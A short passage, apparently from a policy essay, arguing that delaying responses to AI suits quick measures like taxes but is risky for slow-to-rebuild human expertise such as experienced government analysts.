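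Davidson's advice to wait is therefore reasonable for measures that a government could adopt within a year or two of seeing a problem, such as a higher tax on AI companies. Waiting is risky for anything that takes a long time to rebuild. A ministry that stopped training analysts in 2030 could hire new ones in 2040, but it couldn't hire any with ten years' experience doing the work without AI.
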